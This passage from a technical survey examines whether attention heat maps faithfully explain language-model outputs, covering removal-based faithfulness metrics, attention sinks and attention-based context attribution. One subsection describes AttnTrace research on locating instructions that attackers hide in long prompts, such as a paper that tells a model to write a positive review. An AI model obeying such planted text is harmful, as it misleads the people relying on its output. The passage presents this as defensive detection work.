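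These results don't show that attention misleads in models trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for moving its weights away from the words it uses. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models only to copy predictions ($\lambda$ = 0), the average distance in attention stayed between 0.04 and 0.10, far less than when they also rewarded the models for changing their weights. But ordinary training doesn't reward faithful weights either, only good predictions, and it produces recurrent encoders that spread information across positions. Evidence against ordinary heat maps has to come from tests of ordinary models, such as the weak correlations between attention weights and the effect of deleting words.

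Developers can also retrain a model to make its attention easier to read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, with a penalty on every connection between tokens. They kept the prediction loss close to its original level (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo), while the new models used only 0.22% and 0.44% of the possible attention connections, respectively. The circuits for simple tasks (the parts of the model that account for most of its behaviour on them) needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

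Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their results show that a retrained model can do without it, but the original model may still have relied on it. The retrained model's much smaller circuits suggest that the two models work differently inside, so the clearer heat map describes only the retrained one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. A developer can avoid the mismatch between the heat map and the original model by deploying the sparse model instead. The heat map then at least describes the model that makes the decisions, and connections removed by training can't carry information. But the remaining weights still multiply value vectors that the map doesn't show.

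## How faithfulness is tested

If a heat map over words is faithful, changing the highlighted words should change the model's output more than changing the others. This test works for any attribution that ranks words, whether it comes from attention weights, gradients or LIME. Researchers have developed several scores based on it.

### Removing or keeping the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two of the most common scores. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability for the class it predicted, and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, then

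$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the highlighted words, so higher values are better. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those words remain, so lower values are better, although the name suggests the opposite.

Attention gives every word some weight, so one must choose how many top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that people had marked as evidence in the same dataset. Alternatively, one can repeat the test with several cut-offs and average the falls in confidence, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In a short text, one can remove a single word at a time:

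$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[ f(x) - f(x_{-k}) \big]$$

where $N$ is the number of words and $x_{-k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words.

In the example sentence "the film was painfully dull", the attention weights are 0.45 for "dull", 0.30 for "painfully", 0.12 for "film", 0.08 for "was" and 0.05 for "the". These weights and the probabilities of "negative" in the table are invented.

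| k | Text without the top k words | Probability | Text with only the top k words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the film was painfully dull | 0.95 | (empty) | 0.50 |
| 1 | the film was painfully | 0.80 | dull | 0.85 |
| 2 | the film was | 0.55 | painfully dull | 0.93 |
| 3 | the was | 0.50 | film painfully dull | 0.94 |
| 4 | the | 0.50 | film was painfully dull | 0.95 |
| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | the film was painfully dull | 0.95 |

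If the top two words count as highlighted, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Removing one to five words in ranked order lowers the probability by 0.15, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, so the AOPC is 1.90/5 = 0.38. Removing them in reverse order, from "the" to "dull", lowers it by 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.45, so the AOPC is only 0.12.

Plotting the third column against $k$ gives a deletion curve, and plotting the last column gives an insertion curve. Their average heights are

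$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{+k})$$

where $x_{+k}$ contains only the top $k$ words. A good ranking has a low deletion curve and a high insertion curve. Here the averages are 0.57 and 0.92. The AOPC is simply the original probability minus the height of the deletion curve, 0.95 − 0.57.

### Predicting the effect of any removal

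These scores depend only on how the words are ranked. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also depends on how large each word's score is, and it tests arbitrary sets of words instead of only the top ones. *TRAK* (2023) introduced LDS for attributing a model's output to its training examples. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to the parts of a text that a language model reads before it answers.

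The test removes random sets of parts and records the model's probability each time. It then compares these probabilities with the attribution's own predictions, which are the summed scores of the parts that remain:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big( \{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat{f}(v_1), \dots, \hat{f}(v_m)\} \big), \qquad \hat{f}(v) = \sum_j \tau_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if part $j$ remains and 0 if not, $\tau_j$ is its score, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation.

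Four of the shortened texts from the example are enough to show the calculation. The attention weights add up to 0.25 for "the film was", 0.45 for "dull", 0.55 for "the film was painfully" and 0.75 for "painfully dull". The corresponding probabilities are 0.55, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.93. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two texts, so the LDS is 0.8.

A low LDS doesn't always mean that the attribution is wrong, because the LDS adds up scores for individual words, and a sum can't represent how words work in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with groups of training data. One nonlinear method's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the real outcomes, but sums of its scores for single groups had a correlation of only 0.386, because the sums left out the interactions between groups that the method had learned.

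### Randomising the parameters

A check from Adebayo and colleagues needs much less computation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as randomising the model's parameters, or the labels in its training data, and measuring how much the explanation changes. If the heat map stays the same after the trained parameters are randomised, it can't reflect what the model learned. An edge detector applied to a photograph produces sensible-looking outlines of the objects, but it fails this check because it never uses the model.

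For attention, the result depends on which parameters one randomises. Randomising the attention layer's parameters will usually change the attention weights. But in the recurrent classifier, the output layer comes after attention, so changing its parameters $\theta$ does not change the attention weights. In the "what a waste" example, replacing $\theta$ = (1, 1) with (−1, −1) raises the output from 0.085 to 0.915. This changes the prediction to "positive", but the heat map still highlights "waste" with a weight of 0.844.

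Some tests check whether an explanation changes when the model's parameters change. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost any calculation that uses the parameters will give different numbers when they change, even if it ranks the words wrongly both before and after.

### Testing the sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an important word supports or opposes the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a restaurant review that praises the "good service" but also contains the words "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive weights, although they push the prediction in opposite directions.

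Their test takes the word $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it and checks whether the confidence moves the way the score's sign implies:

$$\text{violation if} \quad w(x^*) \cdot \big[ f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*) \big] < 0$$

An attention explanation counts as a faithfulness violation whenever removing the word with the highest attention weight makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

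In models with a simple attention layer, raw attention failed in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In transformers, it failed in 45.4% of cases, hardly better than the 46.8% for random scores. Both transformers answered questions about images, so the transformer result may not hold for text classifiers. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the failure rate to 6.9% in the simple models and, in a version that combines all layers, to 21.2% in the transformers.

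The test counts a 0.001 rise in confidence the same as a 0.5 rise, and a top word with no real effect would fail about half the time by chance. The 45.4% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the top word or image region strongly opposed the answer that often. Failure rates near 50% could come from words that oppose the prediction or from words that hardly matter.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gain from using gradients to the gradient's sign. On Yelp reviews, raw attention failed in 31% of cases, attention times the gradient in 2%, and attention times only the gradient's sign in 16%. But attention times only the gradient's size failed in 15%, and on news topics it failed in 7%, against 18% for the sign alone. Scores that use only the size are never negative, so this improvement must come from ranking a different word first. Raw attention seems to have two separate faults here,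 a missing sign and a poor choice of top word.

### Unusual inputs

The main objection to removal tests, which Bastings and Filippova raised, is that the altered inputs are unlike the model's training data. A film review reduced to "The was" could make the model unsure just because it is strange.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A network trained on normal photographs classified 76.68% of them correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53% accuracy. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the first network's accuracy fell to 0.5% mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

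Removing inputs in order of their ranked importance and measuring how quickly accuracy falls can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with a small artificial dataset in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those numbers, so the ranking scored well.

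Developers can also exploit the difference between normal and altered inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on a dataset of medical trial reports, without changing how well the model did the task. The method includes a detector that recognises text altered by the test. The same method raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65.

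The objection is weaker when one compares two rankings on the same model, since both tests involve unusual texts. It still applies, though, because one ranking may produce more unusual texts than the other.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer is to retrain the model, in a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute importance scores for every training and test image.
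2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for larger fractions.

The new network is trained on altered images, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. On the artificial dataset, the worst ranking removed the 12 useless numbers first, and accuracy under ROAR didn't fall until all 12 were gone. On real photographs, three popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

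Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three retrainings each, 120 in total, but only on small images because of the compute required.

The more basic problem is that ROAR tests new models instead of the one that made the decision. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's results therefore reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones mattered to the original model. Suppose a classifier relies on "waste" and ignores "awful", although the two words usually occur together. If "waste" is removed from all the training texts, a new classifier will learn to use "awful" and may be just as accurate. "Waste" would then seem unimportant under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge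 the problem of redundant features and recommend testing many levels of removal, which helps only if both words rank high enough to be removed at some level.

ROAR also favours some shapes of heat map over others. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the heat maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring makes the test remove solid patches of an image, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels than scattered gaps. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice depended on the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021)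 had already raised this possibility, after smoothing its own method's maps brought its ROAR score level with the best competitors.

### Controlling how much text remains

Retraining a large language model for every test is infeasible. Zhao and Shan (2024) instead remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time and otherwise has it replaced with zeros. The test then measures how much the model's next-word distribution shifts, relative to the shift when every embedding is zero.

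Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this method. (Decoder-only models generate text one token at a time.) Suppose one attribution gives five words the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores. Both rank the words identically, but the method keeps 2.0 words on average with the first and only 1.48 with the second. The first may therefore look more faithful just because the model sees more of the text.

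Their correction raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. With a target of 0.4, the first attribution needs $\alpha$ = 1 and the second $\alpha$ = 0.5, after which their scores are identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1, because one method may find a few decisive words while another covers all the evidence better.

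This makes the comparison between attribution methods fairer but only partly answers the objection about unusual inputs. Each random draw in Huang and Chan's formula still either keeps a word's embedding or sets it to zero, and ordinary language models don't train on zeroed embeddings.

Huang and Chan also separate two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text. In the other, they hold attention at its original values, so the result mainly reflects what the removed words contributed through their value vectors. An attribution can do well on only one version, for the same reason that deleting "waste" and zeroing its attention weight gave different results in the first section.

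### Counting only interventions the model has trained for

The rule in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, mentioned earlier, is stricter, because it counts only interventions that training prepared the model for. It also limits how far the attribution's prediction may be from the actual change in the output:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change in the output score, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the attribution predicts, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, trained its own model to restore randomly masked words. Masking a word is therefore a fair test, since masked text resembles the model's training data.

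The rule answers the objection directly but excludes most existing models. Under the rule, masking can't show which words a language model relied on if the model never saw masked text in training, and the rule provides no other way to find out. Even when masked text is familiar, a model that has learned to fill in gaps might guess from "painfully" that the missing word was something like "dull". Masking "dull" would then measure only what the word added to that guess.

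### Comparing scores between models

Even if every altered text were familiar to the models, the faithfulness scores of two models would not be comparable, partly because a more confident model's probability can fall further. Suppose two models rely on the same words in the same way, but one multiplies its final score by 3. If the first model gives a text a score of 1, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95. If removing the key words brings both scores to 0, both probabilities drop to 0.50. Comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is then 0.23 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, although the same explanation is equally correct for both.

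How a model spreads its reliance over the words also matters. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that simply add up four inputs:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ one at a time, starting with the largest coefficient, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.75. The same procedure lowers the output of $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.90. Both explanations are fully correct, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ depends mostly on one input.

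The same happens in trained transformers. For short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal to find the highest AOPC that any ranking could reach. This maximum averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models.

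Their remedy rescales each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both simple models then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, 120 for five words and more than 3.6 million for ten, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer texts. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It rarely changed which attribution method scored best within one model, so comparing methods within a model doesn't usually require it.

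### Rankings that change with the metric

Even within one model, which method scores better can depend on the metric. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with gradients, LIME and random scores on seven datasets, using recurrent classifiers with an attention layer on top. Attention scored worse than gradients on comprehensiveness for all seven datasets, but better on sufficiency for five.

Redundant words might explain the difference. If attention highlights only one of two redundant words, such as "waste" and "awful", it scores well on sufficiency but close to zero on comprehensiveness.

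LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the datasets, but the metric favors it, because LIME computes its scores from the effects of removing words, which is also what comprehensiveness measures. On five datasets, attention agreed best with the words people had marked as evidence. However, its comprehensiveness was often little better than that of random scores. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

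Liu and colleagues' results show similar reversals for the two image-question transformers. The rank correlations in this table compare the size of the scores with the effects of removal.

| Method | Sign violations (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.189 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
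| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.360 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.190 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.318 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.145 | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.093 | 0.318 | 0.434 |

Adding gradients to the last layer's attention gave the correct sign much more often but lowered the rank correlation from 0.360 to 0.131, so reporting only one of these metrics could make raw attention look either better or worse than the gradient version. Attention times gradient over all layers scored best on every metric. Raw attention found influential parts of the input better than random scores did, but it was hardly better than random at showing whether the top part supports the answer.

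## Predicting which text a language model relied on

Researchers can score the importance of input words without attention, by using gradients, relevance propagation or deleting one word at a time. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention for this. They observed that many researchers wanted to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied reader was usually a model developer, who needs explanations to be faithful more than convincing. They saw no argument for using attention for that aim and reader. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

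They also thought convenience was a poor reason to use attention as an explanation. One line of code computes the gradient for every input word, and this needs only a backward pass on top of the forward pass that produces the prediction. They did not object to research on what attention does inside a model, and they accepted that attention may be useful to other readers or for other purposes.

The challenge has become weaker for large language models, partly because gradients have problems of their own. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports negative alignment scores for both gradient-based and attention-based methods on a test with distracting text. Computing requirements also matter more. Measuring the effect of each sentence in a 98-sentence prompt takes 98 extra runs for every response, and gradients need a lot of extra memory, whereas the model computes its attention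 weights anyway. If those weights predicted the effect of removing text, they could replace the extra runs with little added computation.

### Averaging attention over heads

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, looks for the parts of a prompt that caused a response, which can differ from the parts that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

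Like LIME, the method removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model, which in this case predicts the probability of the original response. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. The fitting procedure favours setting most coefficients to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared these scores with attention weights, which they averaged over all heads in all layers for each token and then added up within each sentence. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

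The calculation and the datasets were the same, so a developer can't tell in advance whether averaged attention will work for a new model. To find out, the developer has to run the ablations that attention was supposed to replace.

Averaging attention weights across heads counts every head equally, although heads attend to very different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and answers a question about the shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on the three field-goal distances that the answer mentions, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put theirs on seemingly unrelated words.

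### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on tokens that contribute little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls these tokens attention sinks. A large weight alone does not make a token a sink. The usual sink in a language model is the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, it often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks.

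A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Weight on a token with a short value vector, such as BERT's separator, adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Two experiments fit this explanation. *AttnComp* (2025) measured the weight on the first token in 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B while the model read retrieved documents. The weight was about the same for the 20 best-ranked documents as for those ranked 41 to 60, but rose substantially when the documents were random. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off heads one at a time in three models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, hardly changed when the heads with the strongest first-token sinks were switched off. Other heads might have compensated for the missing one, so this is weaker evidence about switching off many such heads together.

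How much a sink distorts the ranking of sentences depends on where it is. If a head puts 95% of its weight on a token before the first sentence, only 5% is left for the sentences, so the head has little effect on an average over heads and doesn't distort the ranking. But a sink inside a sentence raises that sentence's score without making the sentence any more influential.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks of this kind in DeepSeek-14B on competition mathematics. The tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 were normal up to layer 22 and then became sinks, with short key and value vectors. Most such tokens carry little meaning, and not all models have them. These sinks could help explain why averaging works for some models and fails for others, but the ContextCite experiments did not test this.

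A short value vector may still affect the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that sinks in models that process several kinds of media had short but structured value vectors, and described their contribution as a shared term added at every position. This term gives no information about which sentence the output depended on.

### Learning one coefficient per head

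Attribution with Attention (AT2), the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the equal average with a weighted one and learns the coefficients from ablations. For a response of $|Y|$ tokens, the score of a part $s$ of the prompt is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s), \qquad a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} \alpha^{(\ell h)}_{ji}$$

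Here $\alpha^{(\ell h)}_{ji}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $i$ when the model produces response token $j$. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts and is the same for every prompt. Summing the scores of the parts that remain gives the predicted effect of a removal, as in the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

Training takes three steps:

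1. Remove each part of a training prompt with probability 1/2, by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head, and record the probability of the original response.
2. Convert the probability $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value and suits a linear model better.
3. Adjust the coefficients to raise the Pearson correlation between the predictions and these measured values, over many prompts.

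In an invented example with two heads, a model has answered "21 yards" to a question about a field goal. The coefficients are 2 for head 1 and 0.2 for head 2. The remaining attention falls on tokens outside the three sentences.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Equal average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teams met on Sunday. | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| Rackers kicked a 21-yard field goal. | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 1.21 |
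| The crowd was loud. | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.21 |

The second sentence, about the field goal, scores 2 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.21. The equal average ranks the sentence about Sunday first, because head 2 puts most of its weight there. AT2 predicts that removing the field-goal sentence lowers the sum from 1.66 to 0.45, while removing the sentence about Sunday lowers it only to 1.42. These numbers have no units. Because a correlation doesn't depend on scale, AT2 learns which removals matter more, but not how much each one lowers the probability.

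### How AT2 compared with other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. They tested it on 400 new examples from each dataset. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarized news and answered questions about supplied text, on four datasets. The researchers used two more datasets for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this model, the scored parts included sentences of its own reasoning.

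They measured how much the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts. They also measured the LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of random removals. They compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradient size, and a ContextCite-style linear model fitted separately to each example from 32 to 256 ablations.

AT2 did better than averaged attention and the gradient throughout. It came close to the models fitted separately using many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

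The method is also fast. Efficient implementations of attention don't store the weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Even then, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass, whereas fitting a model to each example took at least 32 forward passes for similar results. Training AT2 takes as much computation as running 32 ablations on each of 2,000 responses, so it saves computation only if a developer wants to explain more than 2,000 responses. The developer also has to train new coefficients for each language model.

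These results address Bastings and Filippova's point about how much computation the methods need, but only partly address their main challenge. The gradient score in the comparison measures sensitivity, not contribution. The main comparison also leaves out gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, which they had listed as alternatives to attention.

### Where the causal information comes from

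AT2 is trained on the effects of randomly removing text, and the LDS measures how well it predicts such effects. The test prompts were new, so the result shows that one fixed set of coefficients can predict the effect of removing text from prompts outside the training data. But the LDS can't detect cases in which removal itself is misleading, such as when two sentences state the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights miss interactions between parts of the text.

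Before training, all the coefficients are equal, so AT2 starts as averaged attention. Training changes only the coefficients, which are learned from ablations, so the whole improvement comes from them. The attention weights are still necessary, because the coefficients are the same for every prompt and can't pick out a sentence by themselves. AT2 therefore supports the claim that the weights of some heads predict which text matters, once ablations have been used to determine how much to rely on each head. This is a narrower claim than "attention explains the output", and AT2's accuracy doesn't support heat maps made without the ablation step.

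A large coefficient does not prove that the head passed on the information either. Suppose two heads always attend to the same sentence, but the model uses the output of only one. Their attention weights predict the effect of removing the sentence equally well, so training can give a large coefficient to the head whose output the model does not use.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention that attention contributes to the model's whole distribution over next words, not just to the word it produces. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both. A heat map for "cat" may then also highlight evidence for "dog".

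### A test with planted text

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested AT2 on a task where the correct answer is known without ablations. An attacker hides text in a long prompt to make the model respond in a certain way. For example, a research paper might contain a hidden instruction to write a positive review. The attribution method has to find the hidden text.

They found AT2's performance "sub-optimal" and suggest two possible reasons. First, the heads that matter may depend on the task, which would conflict with the finding that general coefficients transfer well. Second, several planted texts can compete for attention. Suppose a token's exponentiated score is 8 and all the others add up to 2, so its weight is 0.8. If the prompt contains a second copy with the same score, each copy's weight is only 8/18, or about 0.44. Each copy then looks less important, even though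 both may be equally able to produce the response.

Their own method scores random subsets of the texts and averages the results, so that competing texts appear together less often. It also counts only the few tokens in each text that receive the most attention. On HotpotQA, its precision and recall in finding planted instructions were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, which relies on removing text. It took about 10 seconds per example, while TracLLM took more than 100.

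This is useful independent evidence, although Wang and colleagues were testing AT2 as a competitor of their own method. Planted instructions are also unusual text, so coefficients learned from ordinary prompts might do worse on them than on news articles. Finding the planted text doesn't always require a faithful explanation, either. For defenders without access to the attacked model, Wang and colleagues propose using the attention weights of another model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Those weights may well locate the attack, but they describe how the other model processed the text.

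### Text the model already knows

Removal can also give a low score to a sentence that fully supports the response. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a prompt whose documentation for a programming library correctly states that a certain command works in an older version. If the model learned this in training, removing the sentence barely changes the answer, so the sentence gets a score near zero, just as an irrelevant sentence would.

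To study this, Trinh and colleagues compared base models with versions they had trained further on some of the relevant documents. They tested ContextCite and three other methods. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after the extra training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. The LDS can't detect the problem because it also measures only what happens after removal.

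Whether these attributions are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on what they are meant to measure. If they measure whether the output depended on having the sentence in the prompt, a score near zero is correct when the model would have given the same answer without it. The extra training may also have changed what the model depends on, in which case the two rankings should differ. A low score does not mean that the sentence fails to support the answer, so a system that discards low-scoring text could throw away evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

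They did not test AT2. But it learns to predict the effects of removal, so an accurate version would also give such sentences low scores.

### Steps of written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step can depend on the prompt and on every earlier step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures these dependencies. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or step at a time and records how the log-probability of each later step changes. A linear model turns the changes into a score for every pair of steps. A text with 10 prompt sentences and 40 steps takes 50 altered runs, because each run measures the effect on all later steps at once.

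Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by removing up to 20% of the earlier steps, in ranked order, and measuring how far the log-probability of a later step fell as more steps were removed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a column. Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, the table shows the best result for each model.

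| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, one removal at a time | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the steps | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

Thought Anchors also blocks one sentence at a time, but it measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over next words. AttriCoT and the test both use the log-probability of the words the model wrote, so part of AttriCoT's lead probably comes from the choice of metric. On logic puzzles the lead almost disappeared, and for Qwen3-8B Thought Anchors did slightly better (292.4 against 291.7). Both methods did much better than asking a language model which steps mattered.

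The method in the last row of the table sets the attention on a step to zero in a single layer and passes the result almost directly to the output, skipping most of the remaining network. This is not a test of heat maps. The low scores suggest that attention in one layer is a poor substitute for removing the step from the text, but they don't show how well a combination of weights from all layers, such as AT2, would do on the same problems.

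When a model reasons at length, a prompt sentence may also influence the answer indirectly, by determining an early step that then determines the answer. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out that many methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. To include indirect influence, their method, CAGE, takes scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated token or sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results.

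Suppose an answer depends 0.1 on each of prompt sentences A and B, and 0.8 on a reasoning step that itself depends 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. A and B have equal direct scores, but adding their influence through the reasoning step gives A 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and B 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models and three datasets and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%.

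The calculation is much like attention rollout, but it traces influence through generated text instead of layers. It has some of the same weaknesses, since it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer and it assumes that influence multiplies along a path. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal calculation.

AttriCoT's removals don't capture the indirect path from A to the answer either, because the reasoning step stays in the text after A is gone. If the step already states the result the model needs, removing A may hardly change the answer, even though the model could not have written the step without it. Measuring the full influence of A requires removing it and letting the model write its reasoning again. Wei and colleagues avoid this because it takes far more computation than rerunning the model on a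 fixed text.

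## Intervening on attention heads

Removing text can show which sentences an answer depended on, but not which parts of the model passed the information along. To find those parts, researchers keep the text the same and change a single head or internal vector while the model runs. These experiments can also test whether a head with a large weight on a word affects the answer through that word.

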